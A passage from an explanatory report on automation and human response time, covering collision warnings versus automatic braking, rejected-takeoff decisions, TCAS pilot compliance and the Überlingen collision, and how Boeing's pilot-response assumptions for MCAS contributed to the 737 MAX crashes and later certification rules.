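$$P_{\text{action}} = P_{\text{hazard detected}} \times P_{\text{inaction detected}}$$

The last factor in the first line can't exceed 1, so a warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking. If the computer detects 95% of hazards and 98% of failures to brake, and 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning prevents 74% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 93%.

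The proof assumes that the two detection steps fail independently and that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them. It also assumes that the warning and the automatic brake have the same sensors and error rates. Under those conditions the conclusion is hard to dispute, but it concerns only the crashes prevented. False activations are equally frequent in both designs, and Inagaki and Sheridan point out that these do more harm when the computer brakes. Unlike the takeoff model, the proof doesn't compare that harm with the crashes prevented, so it can't show on its own that a computer should take over.

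The computer can reduce false activations by taking more time to check the hazard, but a late warning is less useful to the driver.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a computer that blocks a driver's action, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes, even though it never made a mistake.

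A computer that only stops the aircraft before V1 would not prevent the most common mistake in the accident data, which is a pilot wrongly stopping after V1. To prevent that, the computer would have to block the pilot's action. But if it blocked every stop after V1, it would also have overruled a correct decision to stop in about a third of the cases van Es studied.

### The aid's own delay

The F-16's ground collision system waits for the pilot and acts only at the last moment, which works in a dive because no pilot intends to hit the ground. This approach is harder to apply to takeoff, where the last moment to stop is V1. At V1, a pilot who has rightly dismissed a false alert and a pilot who is still hesitating both have the throttles forward, and a computer can't easily distinguish between them. Stopping the aircraft in both cases would lose the benefit of the pilot's judgement.

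An aid's delay can also change whether people act at all. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues studied 36 volunteers who drew routes for spaceships in a tablet game. A new ship appeared every two seconds for five minutes. In one version, an automated aid drew a straight line to the right planet for any ship the player had left alone for two seconds.

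The average number of ships for which players drew the first route fell from 126 without the aid to 23 with it. The researchers had expected players to keep drawing most of the routes themselves and leave the aid only the ones they had no time for. Players became supervisors and redrew about twice as many existing routes as before. Their average score rose by 39%. Leaving the first route to the aid was sensible, because players working alone needed about 2.6 seconds per ship, which was too slow to keep up with the game.

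Goodman and colleagues then built a computer model of the game. The model predicts that people would do more themselves if the aid waited longer. This is weak evidence, because they had no data on other delays and assumed that each extra second would make a player about 11 percentage points less likely to leave a route to the aid.

A tablet game also differs greatly from a cockpit, where an engine failure is rare and a mistake can kill people. But if a computer always responded to engine failures before pilots could, they might prepare less carefully to make the decision themselves. They would still need to make it for burst tyres, open windows and the other problems behind most of the overruns.

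### Whether the pilot must have the final say

David Woods (1989) and Charles Billings (1997) held that people must keep final authority over automation. On that view, a computer may advise the pilot to stop but should not stop the aircraft without the pilot's consent.

One reason is that, as Inagaki and Sheridan describe it, people usually hold the human operator responsible for safety and so expect that person to be in command. Shared control can also be dangerous. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilot then tried to descend while the autopilot kept commanding a climb. Each countered the other with stronger control inputs, and the aircraft crashed.

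Pilots can also handle situations the designers did not foresee. The FAA describes a takeoff in which the right throttle stuck at partial power. The captain tried to stop but could not close that throttle. The aircraft was light and accelerating very quickly, so the captain increased power on the left engine, took off, and later landed safely on one engine. A computer following a simple rule to stop below V1 might have tried to brake against an engine still producing thrust.

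Inagaki accepts that the principle is reasonable, but not that it should always hold. Close to V1, a pilot may have the authority to decide but too little time to do so. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unwise to blame people for an accident merely because they were formally in charge, if they had too little time to act.

*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a compromise for such emergencies. The computer tells the human what it is about to do, then does it without waiting for approval or a veto. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray introduced this in 1997 as level 6.5 on the scale of automation, to make automatic actions less surprising. It could help a pilot avoid working against the computer, but it would not correct a wrong decision by the computer.

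The argument for automatic stopping is strongest when a reliable sensor detects an engine failure in the last second or two before V1. Even then, a designer would need to know how often the sensor gives false alerts, how often pilots hesitate, and how bad each outcome is. The available data on hesitation come mostly from simulators and accidents, which do not show how often pilots hesitate on ordinary flights.

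No airliner in regular service appears to decide automatically whether to stop or continue a takeoff. Many airlines allow only the captain to make this decision. Designers have instead automated some related tasks. Some modern aircraft announce V1 automatically, and many can apply full braking as soon as the pilot closes the throttles. Most modern aircraft also suppress some system warnings during takeoff, typically from 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet. Even an engine fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after V1, because a pilot who heard it on the runway might try to stop.

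## Collision warnings between airliners

Two airline crews on a collision course usually have more time to act than a pilot whose engine fails near V1. But their aircraft have to move apart, and they may still collide if both climb.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) chooses a direction for each crew. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. US law has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, following a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. In its basic form, TCAS only gives instructions, and the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

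### From distance to an order

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, closing speed and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time to closest approach. If two jets are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, they are about 30 seconds from closest approach.

TCAS estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other and how soon they will be at the same altitude, and it normally alerts the crew only when both times are short. If the aircraft drift together slowly, the estimated time can stay long even when they are very close, so TCAS also alerts the crew if the other aircraft comes within a fixed distance.

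The first alert is a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend, level off or avoid certain vertical speeds. The software selects the order by projecting both flight paths and comparing the separation that a climb and a descent would produce. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first system to select a direction transmits its choice, and the other normally selects the opposite direction.

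Alerting pilots earlier would give them more time, but the FAA notes that it would also produce more unnecessary alerts. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS gives no orders to climb or descend, only traffic advisories about 20 seconds before closest approach. The airliner and army helicopter that collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, were at about 300 feet, too low for TCAS to order a climb.

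### What a second of delay costs

TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot will start to respond within 5 seconds of the first order, accelerate up or down at 0.25 g, and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Manufacturers make a similar assumption about pilot response when they certify an aircraft against system failures.

If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the order, the FAA expects pilots to respond within 2.5 seconds, at about 0.35 g. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, an online aid for judging pilots' responses, uses 0.35 g only for these changes and keeps 0.25 g for other changed orders.

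If an aircraft is flying level when the first order comes, the height it gains or loses by closest approach is

$$h = v(t-d) - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t$ is the time from the order to closest approach, $d$ the pilot's delay, $v$ the vertical speed and $a$ the acceleration. At 1,500 feet per minute, $v$ is 25 feet per second, so each second of delay costs 25 feet. The last term is the height lost while the aircraft builds up speed, which is about 39 feet. With 25 seconds to closest approach and a 5-second delay, the aircraft moves 461 feet.

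A delay matters more when the order reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent. If the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute and the order is to climb at the same rate, each second of delay leaves it 50 feet lower than it would have been without the delay.

The table gives the standard alert times and the vertical separation that TCAS aims for. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how long a pilot could wait and still achieve that separation if both aircraft start level at the same height and only one manoeuvres.

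| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Order | Separation aimed for | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft | 1.4 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft | 6.4 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft | 9.4 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft | 12.4 s |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft | 9.4 s |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 700 ft | 5.4 s |

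A pilot who takes the assumed 5 seconds to respond is fast enough in every band except the lowest. In that band, the aircraft achieve full separation only if both manoeuvre or they are already at different heights. If both manoeuvre, each pilot can take up to 7.4 seconds to respond.

These delays are shorter than the full time available to prevent a collision, because the separation includes a safety margin. A pilot at 30,000 feet who needed to move just 100 feet could wait about 29 seconds, but that would leave very little allowance for errors in the reported altitudes.

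### How pilots respond

The most detailed European figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection, and serviceability*, a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. They used a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours and found 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds, most of which they could assess.

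The first method checked whether each aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. By this measure, pilots followed only 38% of orders, responded too weakly to 24%, and flew the opposite way on 34%. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal to pilots and controllers from their international federations, repeats the 38% and 34% figures and calls the trend alarming.

But even a pilot whose response exactly matches the TCAS design assumptions can fail this test. A level aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute at 0.25 g, or 8.1 seconds including the 5-second delay. An aircraft ordered to level off during a climb may also still be climbing eight seconds later, even though the pilot is correctly reducing its climb rate.

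Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows for the reaction time and the acceleration. With this method, pilots followed 55% of orders and flew opposite to only 1%. The results varied greatly with the type of order:

| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend (270 orders) | Level off (759 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 63% |
| Too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No response | 23% | 4% |
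| Opposite | 3% | under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

Slowness alone does not explain the missing responses. Eight seconds after a climb or descend order, 63 crews had not responded. Four seconds later, TCAS was still giving the order to 41 of them. Of those 41, only one had begun to move the right way, and four had moved the wrong way. If the crews had only needed a little longer, many more should have responded by then.

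Some of the pilots who did not respond may have decided not to. The FAA says that most cases of no response occur when pilots can see the other aircraft or are approaching parallel runways. US rules allow pilots to disregard an order if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found many poor responses at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft. They did not investigate the reasons.

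In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (2017), Londner and Moss examined 80,955 US encounters that began with a climb or descend order. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which researches collision avoidance for the FAA. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% complied, even though this test is easier than Eurocontrol's. The radar updated too slowly to measure how long pilots took to respond.

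Pilots complied with only 29% of orders to reverse their current climb or descent. Part of the gap between these and other orders comes from how compliance is defined, since a pilot already climbing at 400 feet per minute counts as complying with a climb order without doing anything. Approaches to parallel runways also lower the figure, because obeying a climb order there means abandoning the landing. Without those approaches, compliance was 47% for reversing orders and about 68% for other orders.

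The wording of an order can also cause mistakes. An earlier version of TCAS gave the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The current version replaces it with "Level off, level off", which leaves the pilot less to work out.

### The effect on collision risk

A missed order often does no harm. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US orders went to aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Compliance figures alone are therefore a poor measure of danger.

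Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. For climb and descend orders, the average vertical distance was about 460 feet in the seven cases where pilots followed the order, 280 feet in the 26 where they didn't respond, and about 100 feet in the two where they did the opposite. One crew that didn't respond passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's altitude. The samples are very small, but the differences are in the expected direction.

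Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters, many of them dangerous, and calculated TCAS's risk ratio for near collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The estimated risk rose when they assumed that pilots complied at an average rate instead of perfectly. It rose again when they let compliance depend on the encounter, because pilots tended to comply less in the more dangerous ones.

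An example with invented numbers shows why the average is misleading. Suppose two kinds of encounter are equally common, and without TCAS the first would produce 30 near collisions and the second 10. Pilots follow 50% of orders in the first kind and 82% in the second, an average of 66%. If following an order always prevents a near collision, about 17 would remain, but a calculation using the average gives about 14.

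The FAA reports safety studies in which TCAS reduced near collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it. The studies also found that it would cause a few near collisions that would not otherwise have happened. TCAS relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports, and it can't prevent the other pilot from manoeuvring in a way that defeats its order.

### The Überlingen collision

In July 2002, a passenger aircraft and a freighter collided at about 34,900 feet near Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Both crews had received TCAS alerts. TCAS ordered the passenger crew to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction to descend. The freighter's crew also descended, following their own TCAS order.

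At that altitude, TCAS gives its order about 35 seconds before closest approach. If the passenger plane's crew had started a standard climb after 5 seconds, they would have gained about 710 feet. They had enough time to carry out the order, but they followed the controller's instruction instead, and responding to the controller faster would not have helped.

According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), there was no clear, shared procedure for conflicts between TCAS orders and air traffic control instructions. Aviation authorities then decided that TCAS orders take precedence. The two can still conflict, because most controllers don't know about a TCAS order until a pilot reports it.

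The accident also led to a change in the software. In some encounters where one crew disobeyed and both aircraft were climbing or descending together, TCAS failed to reverse its orders. The current version detects this situation and can tell the crew that obeyed to change direction. That crew has less time than it had for the first order and is expected to respond in only 2.5 seconds. In the Eurocontrol recordings, pilots failed to follow more than half of the roughly 30 later orders that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. That result comes from the stricter method, but pilots still had 8 seconds to respond, more than three times the expected delay.

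### Letting the autopilot follow the order

The standard procedure is to disconnect the autopilot and follow the collision-avoidance order by hand. Paule Botargues, the engineer in charge of developing Airbus's alternative, argued in HindSight (2008) that this makes the problem worse, because orders surprise and stress the crew, who must then use an unfamiliar flying technique. She blamed this for responses that were late, excessive or opposite to the order, some of which had injured people in the cabin.

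Airbus's system connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when TCAS issues an order, it flies the required climb or descent while the crew monitors. If the autopilot is off, guidance bars on the pilot's display show how to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed just inside the permitted range and can use up to 0.3 g. Once the conflict is over, it guides the aircraft back towards its original altitude.

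Pilots can override the automatic system and return to the manual procedure at any time, according to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021). In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of TCAS orders. This shows that pilots accept the system, but not how many collisions or near collisions it prevents. Airbus now fits the system to all new aircraft, although in 2021 only slightly more than 30% of the A320 and A330 fleet had it active.

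The F-16's ground collision system waits until the last moment, but the Airbus autopilot acts as soon as TCAS issues a command. An immediate response allows a gentler manoeuvre. If the autopilot starts after one second instead of five, the aircraft gains another 100 feet of separation at the standard vertical speed. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, though it can disrupt air traffic control and occasionally bring the airliner closer to a third aircraft.

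Acting at once also means following orders that a pilot might reasonably have ignored. Airbus has a separate function to reduce the number of such orders. TCAS issues many of its orders when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. After a traffic advisory, the function slows the climb or descent earlier, so that TCAS does not order the crew to level off.

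If the autopilot had been following TCAS, the passenger aircraft at Überlingen would have started to climb unless its crew had intervened to obey the controller. Automatic execution means pilots don't need to respond quickly, but as long as they can override it, they still need to know which instruction takes precedence.

### ACAS X and drones

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS. Its designers use computer optimisation to choose the best instruction for each situation, so the choice depends on how they assume pilots will respond. Early research assumed that pilots always respond as expected. Later work used a range of delays and strengths of response, because a system optimised for perfect pilots can be less safe with real ones.

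Because pilots don't follow every order, the best order can differ from the one that would be best if they did. Suppose a descent would prevent 95% of collisions if pilots always followed the order, and a climb would prevent 80%. The aircraft is already climbing, so pilots follow 47% of descend orders and 68% of climb orders, as in the US data without parallel approaches. The descend order would then prevent about 45% of collisions and the climb order about 54%. If an autopilot carried out every order, the descend order would be better.

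Londner and Moss expected a mixture of automatic and manual responses for drones. ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, allows for both, and it can order turns as well as climbs and descents. A remote pilot may respond more slowly than one on board because the radio link adds a delay. If the link and the pilot together take 8 seconds and an onboard autopilot takes 1 second, the 7-second difference amounts to 175 feet of climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

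A drone that climbs at only 500 feet per minute loses less height for each second of delay, but even with an instant response, it would climb only about 200 feet in 25 seconds. It would therefore need an earlier order or a turn, whether a person or a computer was flying it.

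## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

An autopilot that flies a collision-avoidance order removes the need for a quick human response, as long as the automation is right. When an automatic function acts wrongly, it creates the hazard, and a pilot has to counter it in time. The designer still has to compare the time available with the time required, but the pilot is now the backup for the automation.

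This arrangement failed twice on the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that the pilots would stop it.

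### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract the engines' effect and so improve handling, not to make up for slow pilots.

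*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the original version of MCAS. It could act only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

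Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. That is reasonable when the angle of attack really is high, because the reading falls as the nose drops. A faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. The crew could end it by setting two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and then trimming by hand.

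Countering repeated activations is much harder than responding quickly once. Suppose a pilot has a 97% chance of countering each activation fully and in time, and that the attempts are independent. Over 20 activations, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. The movement left uncorrected after each activation also adds up. If the pilot reverses only four fifths of each movement, five cycles leave the stabiliser as far out of position as one uncountered activation.

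### The four-second assumption

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a more severe rating brings stricter design requirements. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

According to the NTSB, Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would respond in time. It expected them to notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier, then immediately pull back and re-trim without needing exceptional skill or strength. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure that includes the cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's flight-test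 guide, which told manufacturers to assume "immediate action" to relieve the control forces.

The FAA's guidance for test flights says test pilots should allow at least one second to recognise a malfunction and then one to three seconds to react. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, summarises findings from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined the aircraft's certification. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to use the FAA's figures as a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

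A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and could recover at once, so waiting makes the test harder. When the same delay is used as a design assumption, it becomes a prediction of how quickly airline pilots will respond to a malfunction they don't expect. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures, even for flight tests.

A rough calculation shows how much safety depended on the assumed pilot response. Suppose MCAS activates falsely once in 100,000 flight hours, roughly the limit for a "major" failure, and that the result is catastrophic if the crew takes more than 10 seconds to respond. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, so crews could be late only once in 10,000 activations. If their response times are lognormal with a median of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, they will be late 3.3% of the time, more than 300 times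 the limit. Even with the smaller log standard deviation of 0.28 that the NRC suggests for control-room actions, they would be late at about five times the limit.

Aircraft manufacturers don't have to make this calculation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessments, states that estimating the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise the failure and can act without excessive workload, the manufacturer may assume the action succeeds. This in effect sets the probability of a late response to zero, whereas the NRC's method for nuclear operators requires an estimate of that probability.

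The rating also affected the choice of sensors. Under the current rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer that rated a false MCAS activation as catastrophic could not let one faulty sensor trigger it.

### What Boeing tested

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the column increase.

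Boeing's simulator tests did not include the other alarms that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would cause. Boeing told the NTSB that it had not simulated specific faults because the tests concerned the response to an unintended MCAS activation, whatever its cause. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard in a simulator again, and Boeing kept the same hazard rating.

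Boeing also had evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. One of its test pilots judged the outcome of a simulator scenario catastrophic when the response time was more than 10 seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, uses this test as one of its main pieces of evidence about pilot response.

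If a four-second response was safe and a response of just over 10 seconds was not, the time available in that scenario was between the two. A pilot who responded exactly as assumed would then have had at most about six seconds to spare. The margin would have differed at other speeds and altitudes, but the test should have cast doubt on a rating that depended on a quick response.

### Three crews with the same fault

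The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The NTSB compared that flight with the two crash flights, using preliminary data from their flight recorders.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read too high by | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
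| Use of cutout switches | after several activations | none | after two activations |
| Outcome | landed using manual trim | crashed | crashed after another activation |

On the flight that landed, the crew countered several activations with the trim switches before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. The captain then turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned the motor off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

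The next day's crew also responded to the first activation by trimming the nose up. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, or more than once every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered each movement, but only partly in the last few cases.

These pilots were able to respond to a single activation, but they did not manage to work out the cause and shut it off. Measuring how fast pilots counter the first movement would therefore have left out the time needed for diagnosis, which was the longer part of the total.

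The Ethiopian captain began to trim the nose up about 12 seconds after the start of the first nine-second movement, or three times the assumed four seconds. His first response probably came earlier, when he pulled on the column. The aircraft was still in the air after this delay, so Boeing's 10-second result did not apply to every situation.

His first correction was only partial, and MCAS activated again about five seconds later. He fully countered this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim. They had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up.

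About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim commands, so the crew had probably turned the motor back on to relieve that force. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

### Competing alarms and surprise

The false sensor reading triggered MCAS and also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side disagree with those on the first officer's side, which produced further alerts. According to the NTSB, several alarms at once increase pilots' workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and only the last dealt with MCAS.

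This was harder because the crews were already dealing with one apparent emergency when the more dangerous one started. The stick shaker began as the aircraft lifted its nose for takeoff, but MCAS couldn't act until the flaps were up. Pilots are also supposed to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, so the warning may have made an automatic nose-down movement seem less out of place, though the recorder data can't show whether it did.

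Boeing had concluded that pilots would identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and resumed after a pause, so each correction seemed to work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS from pilots' manuals and training, so most pilots had no reason to suspect it.

Researchers had described the problem long before the crashes. In 1996, an FAA team warned that on some aircraft the variety of secondary alarms made it hard for crews to find the main failure. In 2005, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes of NASA found that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, leading to late responses or the wrong priorities. The NTSB also compares the two crashes to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of messages did not help the crew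 recognise that ice had blocked the airspeed probes.

Measurements of response time support the same conclusion. GAMA cites FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. These studies are weak evidence about airline crews, who have more training and a second pilot to help. A 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams is more relevant because it tested active airline pilots. Those pilots took substantially longer than the FAA's figures allow, even when they expected the event. Pilots also comply inconsistently with collision warnings, even though each warning is a single clear order.

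None of these studies measured how airline crews respond to a false MCAS activation with all its alarms. The evidence is therefore enough to conclude that four seconds was too optimistic, but not to determine the right figure.

### Whether the crews were at fault

Some people blamed the crashes mainly on the pilots. Their best evidence is the flight that landed safely, because its crew had the same aircraft with the same fault and knew no more about MCAS. The runaway stabiliser procedure was part of normal training, and the Lion Air 610 crew had several minutes to use it.

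The Ethiopian crew also had a warning that the Lion Air crews did not. On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the repeated nose-down movements that a faulty sensor could cause. It instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight, but the Ethiopian crew apparently moved them back.

These points may explain why one crew survived and two did not, but they are a poor defence of Boeing's assessment. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed went through several activations before using the switches, and then briefly turned the motor back on. A designer can hardly rely on pilots to prevent a crash when only one crew in three recovers.

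Better training might well have saved both aircraft. But manufacturers sell airliners to airlines all over the world, whose pilots vary in skill and experience. The NTSB notes that industry experts generally agree that designers should limit the consequences of human error. On that view, the design has to allow for a mistake that some ordinary crews will make, even if a better crew would not have made it.

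Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two aircraft of a design that met them had crashed in under five months.

### The redesigned MCAS and the alarms

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The new version compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays inactive if they disagree significantly. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it limits the movement so that the pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column alone.

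With these changes, a single faulty sensor should no longer trigger MCAS. If a false activation still occurs, the pilots have much more time to deal with it. The drawback is that MCAS is unavailable after a sensor fault, but the pilots can fly without it. The F-16's ground collision system also goes inactive when it might cause an accident.

In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then every other airliner manufacturer, to reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for all the alarms a fault could cause. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop reliable methods for checking such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most, and to require their installation.

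Work on the alarms has taken longer than work on MCAS. A 2022 law requires further changes to the 737 MAX, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. In a December 2025 notice, the FAA (2025) said it planned to evaluate these changes first for the 737-10, the largest version, and then for the other models, including aircraft already in service. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) certified the smallest version, the 737-7, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts.

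### New rules on response time

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus.

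But according to the text reproduced by GAMA, the ban begins only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations. Those regulations are to follow from an expert review of pilot response, and the law requires the FAA to issue only those it considers necessary.

In February 2021, the FAA was beginning a literature review of how long pilots take to respond to alerts (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). That month, the Transportation Department's inspector general urged the agency to update its guidance on pilot reaction times (The Columbian, *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it would complete them by 2025 (Air Freight News, *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*). It aimed to update the reaction-time guidance by the end of 2025 (Broderick, *FAA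 Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*). In 2023, the department's auditors still reported that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations (Airliner Watch, 2023).

The FAA does not appear to have published the revised guidance as of early December 2026, so nobody outside the agency can yet tell whether the figures will change.

The most recent published figures are in the FAA's *AC 25.671-1*, guidance on flight controls from August 2024. It adds three delays:

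$$T_{\text{delay}} = T_{\text{recognition}} + T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{disconnect}}$$

The last term is the time needed to operate any switch that disconnects the faulty system. Recognition should normally take at least one second. Reaction takes three seconds if the autopilot is flying but one second if a pilot is flying by hand, unless one pilot has to transfer control to the other. MCAS acts only in manual flight, so a manufacturer assessing a similar function today could assume a delay of two seconds plus the time to operate the switches.

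The FAA's draft *Control Systems* (2022) described these reaction times as "not less than" one or three seconds. The final version gives fixed values instead, but keeps a one-second minimum for recognition, which it defines by what a pilot "in service operation" would notice. A manufacturer can therefore still allow for surprise and competing alarms, but only in the recognition time.

The companion guidance on safety assessments is stricter about checking assumptions. The FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a failure and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and how the number of simultaneous failures may affect performance. If Boeing had followed this advice, it would probably have had to test MCAS together with the stick shaker and the other alerts. But the guidance doesn't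 require anyone to estimate how often crews will respond late.

The manufacturers' association GAMA recommended in 2023 that the industry develop a way to demonstrate realistic response times, using representative pilots and including the effect of surprise. Its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) offers a voluntary method for identifying possible crew errors and judging how severe they would be with and without safeguards.

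A third publication, GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), recommends that manufacturers include some pilots with close to the minimum experience and some with more than 3,000 flight hours, and exclude test pilots who helped develop the design or the test. It also recommends that training before the test not emphasise one failure so heavily that the crews expect it.

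The recommended number of crews is only three to five. If 10% of crews would respond too late to a particular failure, there is a 59% chance that all five crews in a test would respond in time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of crews would be late, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 crews with no late responses. A test with five crews can reveal that a set of alarms confuses most pilots, but it is likely to miss the occasional late response that would turn a "major" failure into a catastrophic one.

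## How quickly drivers take back control of automated cars

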